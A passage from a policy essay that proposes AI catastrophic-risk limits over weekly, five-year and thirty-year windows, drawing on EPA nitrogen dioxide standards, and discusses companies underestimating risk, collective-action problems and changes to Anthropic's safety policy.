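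| Onset time | 4 months from the first infection to a million deaths | 10 years from the first such service until most services are like it |
| Point of no return | 3 weeks after the first infection, when travellers have carried the virus to several continents | 8 years after the first such service, when nobody is left who could train new staff |
| Window | 1 year | 5 years in a row |
| Horizon | 2027 to 2036 | 2027 to 2056 |
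| Chance within the horizon | 1% | 5% |

Filling in every field exposes mistakes that a single probability would hide. For the slow threat, the latency, onset time and window add up to 19 years, so with a ten-year horizon the probability would be zero whatever the evidence. Even with a thirty-year horizon, contracts signed after 2037 can't lead to a loss that counts by the end of 2056. An analyst who dated the loss by its point of no return could include contracts signed as late as 2044.

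Although the virus is a sudden threat, its entry suggests spending money on the slow part, before an outbreak. Officials would have three years to catch the people making the virus or stop them from buying synthetic DNA, but only three weeks to contain an outbreak that they might not have noticed yet.

The two chances in the last row are not directly comparable because they cover different periods. The 5 percent covers thirty years, but it isn't spread evenly over them, since a loss of this kind can't count until about 2046. If it were spread evenly, it would come to about 1.7 percent per decade, only slightly more than the 1 percent for the virus.

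### One pollutant, two limits

American air-quality law already limits the same pollutant over different periods. Since 1971, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has limited nitrogen dioxide, a gas that comes largely from traffic and power plants, to an average of 53 parts per billion over a year. In 2010 the EPA added an hourly limit of 100 parts per billion because studies had linked short exposures to breathing problems, especially in people with asthma.

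A place has to meet both limits. If the level near a motorway is 110 for one hour every weekday and 20 the rest of the time, the place fails the hourly limit even though its yearly average is only about 23. A town with a constant level of 60 fails the yearly limit, although it stays well below the hourly one.

The EPA averages other pollutants over different periods, such as eight hours for ozone and three months for lead. It chooses each period based on how the pollutant harms people, much as engineers choose a rainfall duration based on the drain they are designing.

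Two features of these limits wouldn't suit AI catastrophes. To apply the hourly limit, officials take the highest hourly reading from each day, set aside roughly the worst seven days of each year, and average the results over three years. This keeps a few days of freak weather from deciding the outcome, but in a catastrophe the worst day is what matters. Officials can also measure the air and act when it gets too dirty, but a limit on the chance of catastrophe has to rely on an estimate, because by the time anyone could measure the deaths, it would be too late to prevent them.

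### Separate limits for days, years and decades

A government could set similar limits for AI. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| Window | Harm that counts | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 10,000 deaths | 0.1% from 2027 to 2036 |
| Five years | 100,000 deaths | 0.1% from 2027 to 2036 |
| Thirty years | 300,000 deaths, or human influence below half its 2025 level for five years in a row | 0.3% from 2027 to 2056 |

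The limit on deaths rises with the length of the window, but it must rise more slowly than the window lengthens. Thirty years contain six five-year periods, so any process that kills 600,000 people in thirty years must kill at least 100,000 in one of those periods. A thirty-year limit of 600,000 deaths would therefore add nothing to a five-year limit of 100,000. A thirty-year limit of 300,000 would also cover a process that kills 10,000 people a year, which the five-year limit misses because only 50,000 die in any five years.

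The acceptable chances also need to be considered together. Each comes to about 0.1 percent per decade, so the chance per decade of breaking at least one limit would be between 0.1 and 0.3 percent, depending on how often the same event breaks several. A government that wanted to keep the total at 0.1 percent would have to make each limit stricter, as American regulators did when they set separate limits for each danger in a rocket launch.

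Slow harms are hard to measure. There is no agreed measure of human influence, and a forecast for 2056 can't be checked for decades. Koessler and colleagues accept that it may be sensible to start with harms that are easy to count, such as deaths, but they argue for developing better measures of the others rather than neglecting them. The indicators suggested earlier, such as the time needed to run a service without AI, are a first step towards such measures.

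A threshold based on a weak measure can also trigger milder consequences than one based on a strong measure. Koessler and colleagues propose that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run further tests, without automatically stopping a release. That seems right for the thirty-year limit, because a doubtful estimate of lost influence is a good reason to investigate a product but not to ban it.

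Another objection is that no single developer causes a slow harm. If twenty companies each add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, each can truthfully call its contribution small, while the total is almost 4 percent. Koessler and colleagues also point out that choosing a baseline is hard. If a company may count its competitors' expected models as part of the existing risk, every company can justify being reckless by assuming that the others will be.

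Anthropic changed its policy partly for this reason. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 version set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

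Air-quality law offers a partial answer, because its limits apply to the air in a place, whoever pollutes it. Each American state has to plan how its factories, power plants and traffic will together stay within them. A government could likewise apply the thirty-year limit to the whole country, then give companies, ministries and employers narrower duties, such as keeping enough trained staff to run a service by hand. This works less well across national borders. The EPA can require one state to cut pollution that drifts into another, but no regulator has that power over AI companies in both the United States and China.

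Governments may also be slow to set such a limit. Behrens and Özcan observe that industries have often adopted risk thresholds only after a disaster drew attention. The United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. Sahoo warns that slow losses may bring no such disaster.

One objection is that more limits give companies more numbers to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues warn that even one risk threshold gives a company an incentive to produce a low estimate, and the estimates are uncertain enough to make this easy. With three limits, a company could also describe a threat as slow so that only the thirty-year limit applied. There would be more false alarms too, and companies could reasonably complain about them. If each of the three limits had an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at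 least one would be about 14 percent.

The best reply is to apply every limit to every threat, however a company labels it. Several limits are then harder to evade than one. With only the one-week limit, a product that killed 9,000 people every week would pass, although it would kill more than 2 million in five years.

This doesn't stop companies from underestimating the risk in all three windows at once. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. A company could also divide a threat into steps and have different people estimate the risk of each one, which makes it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate. For a biological attack, the steps might be thinking up the weapon, acquiring the materials, producing enough of it and releasing it. For the slow threat in the sample entry, they could be the signing of the contracts,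 the loss of skills and the failure of retraining.

Outside checks are still limited. Anthropic has committed to a full external review of a risk report when the report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval. Companies also control how long their thresholds last. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and a fifth took effect in July. A company that can change its policy this often can't credibly promise to keep a limit for thirty years, so a limit that long would have to come from law.
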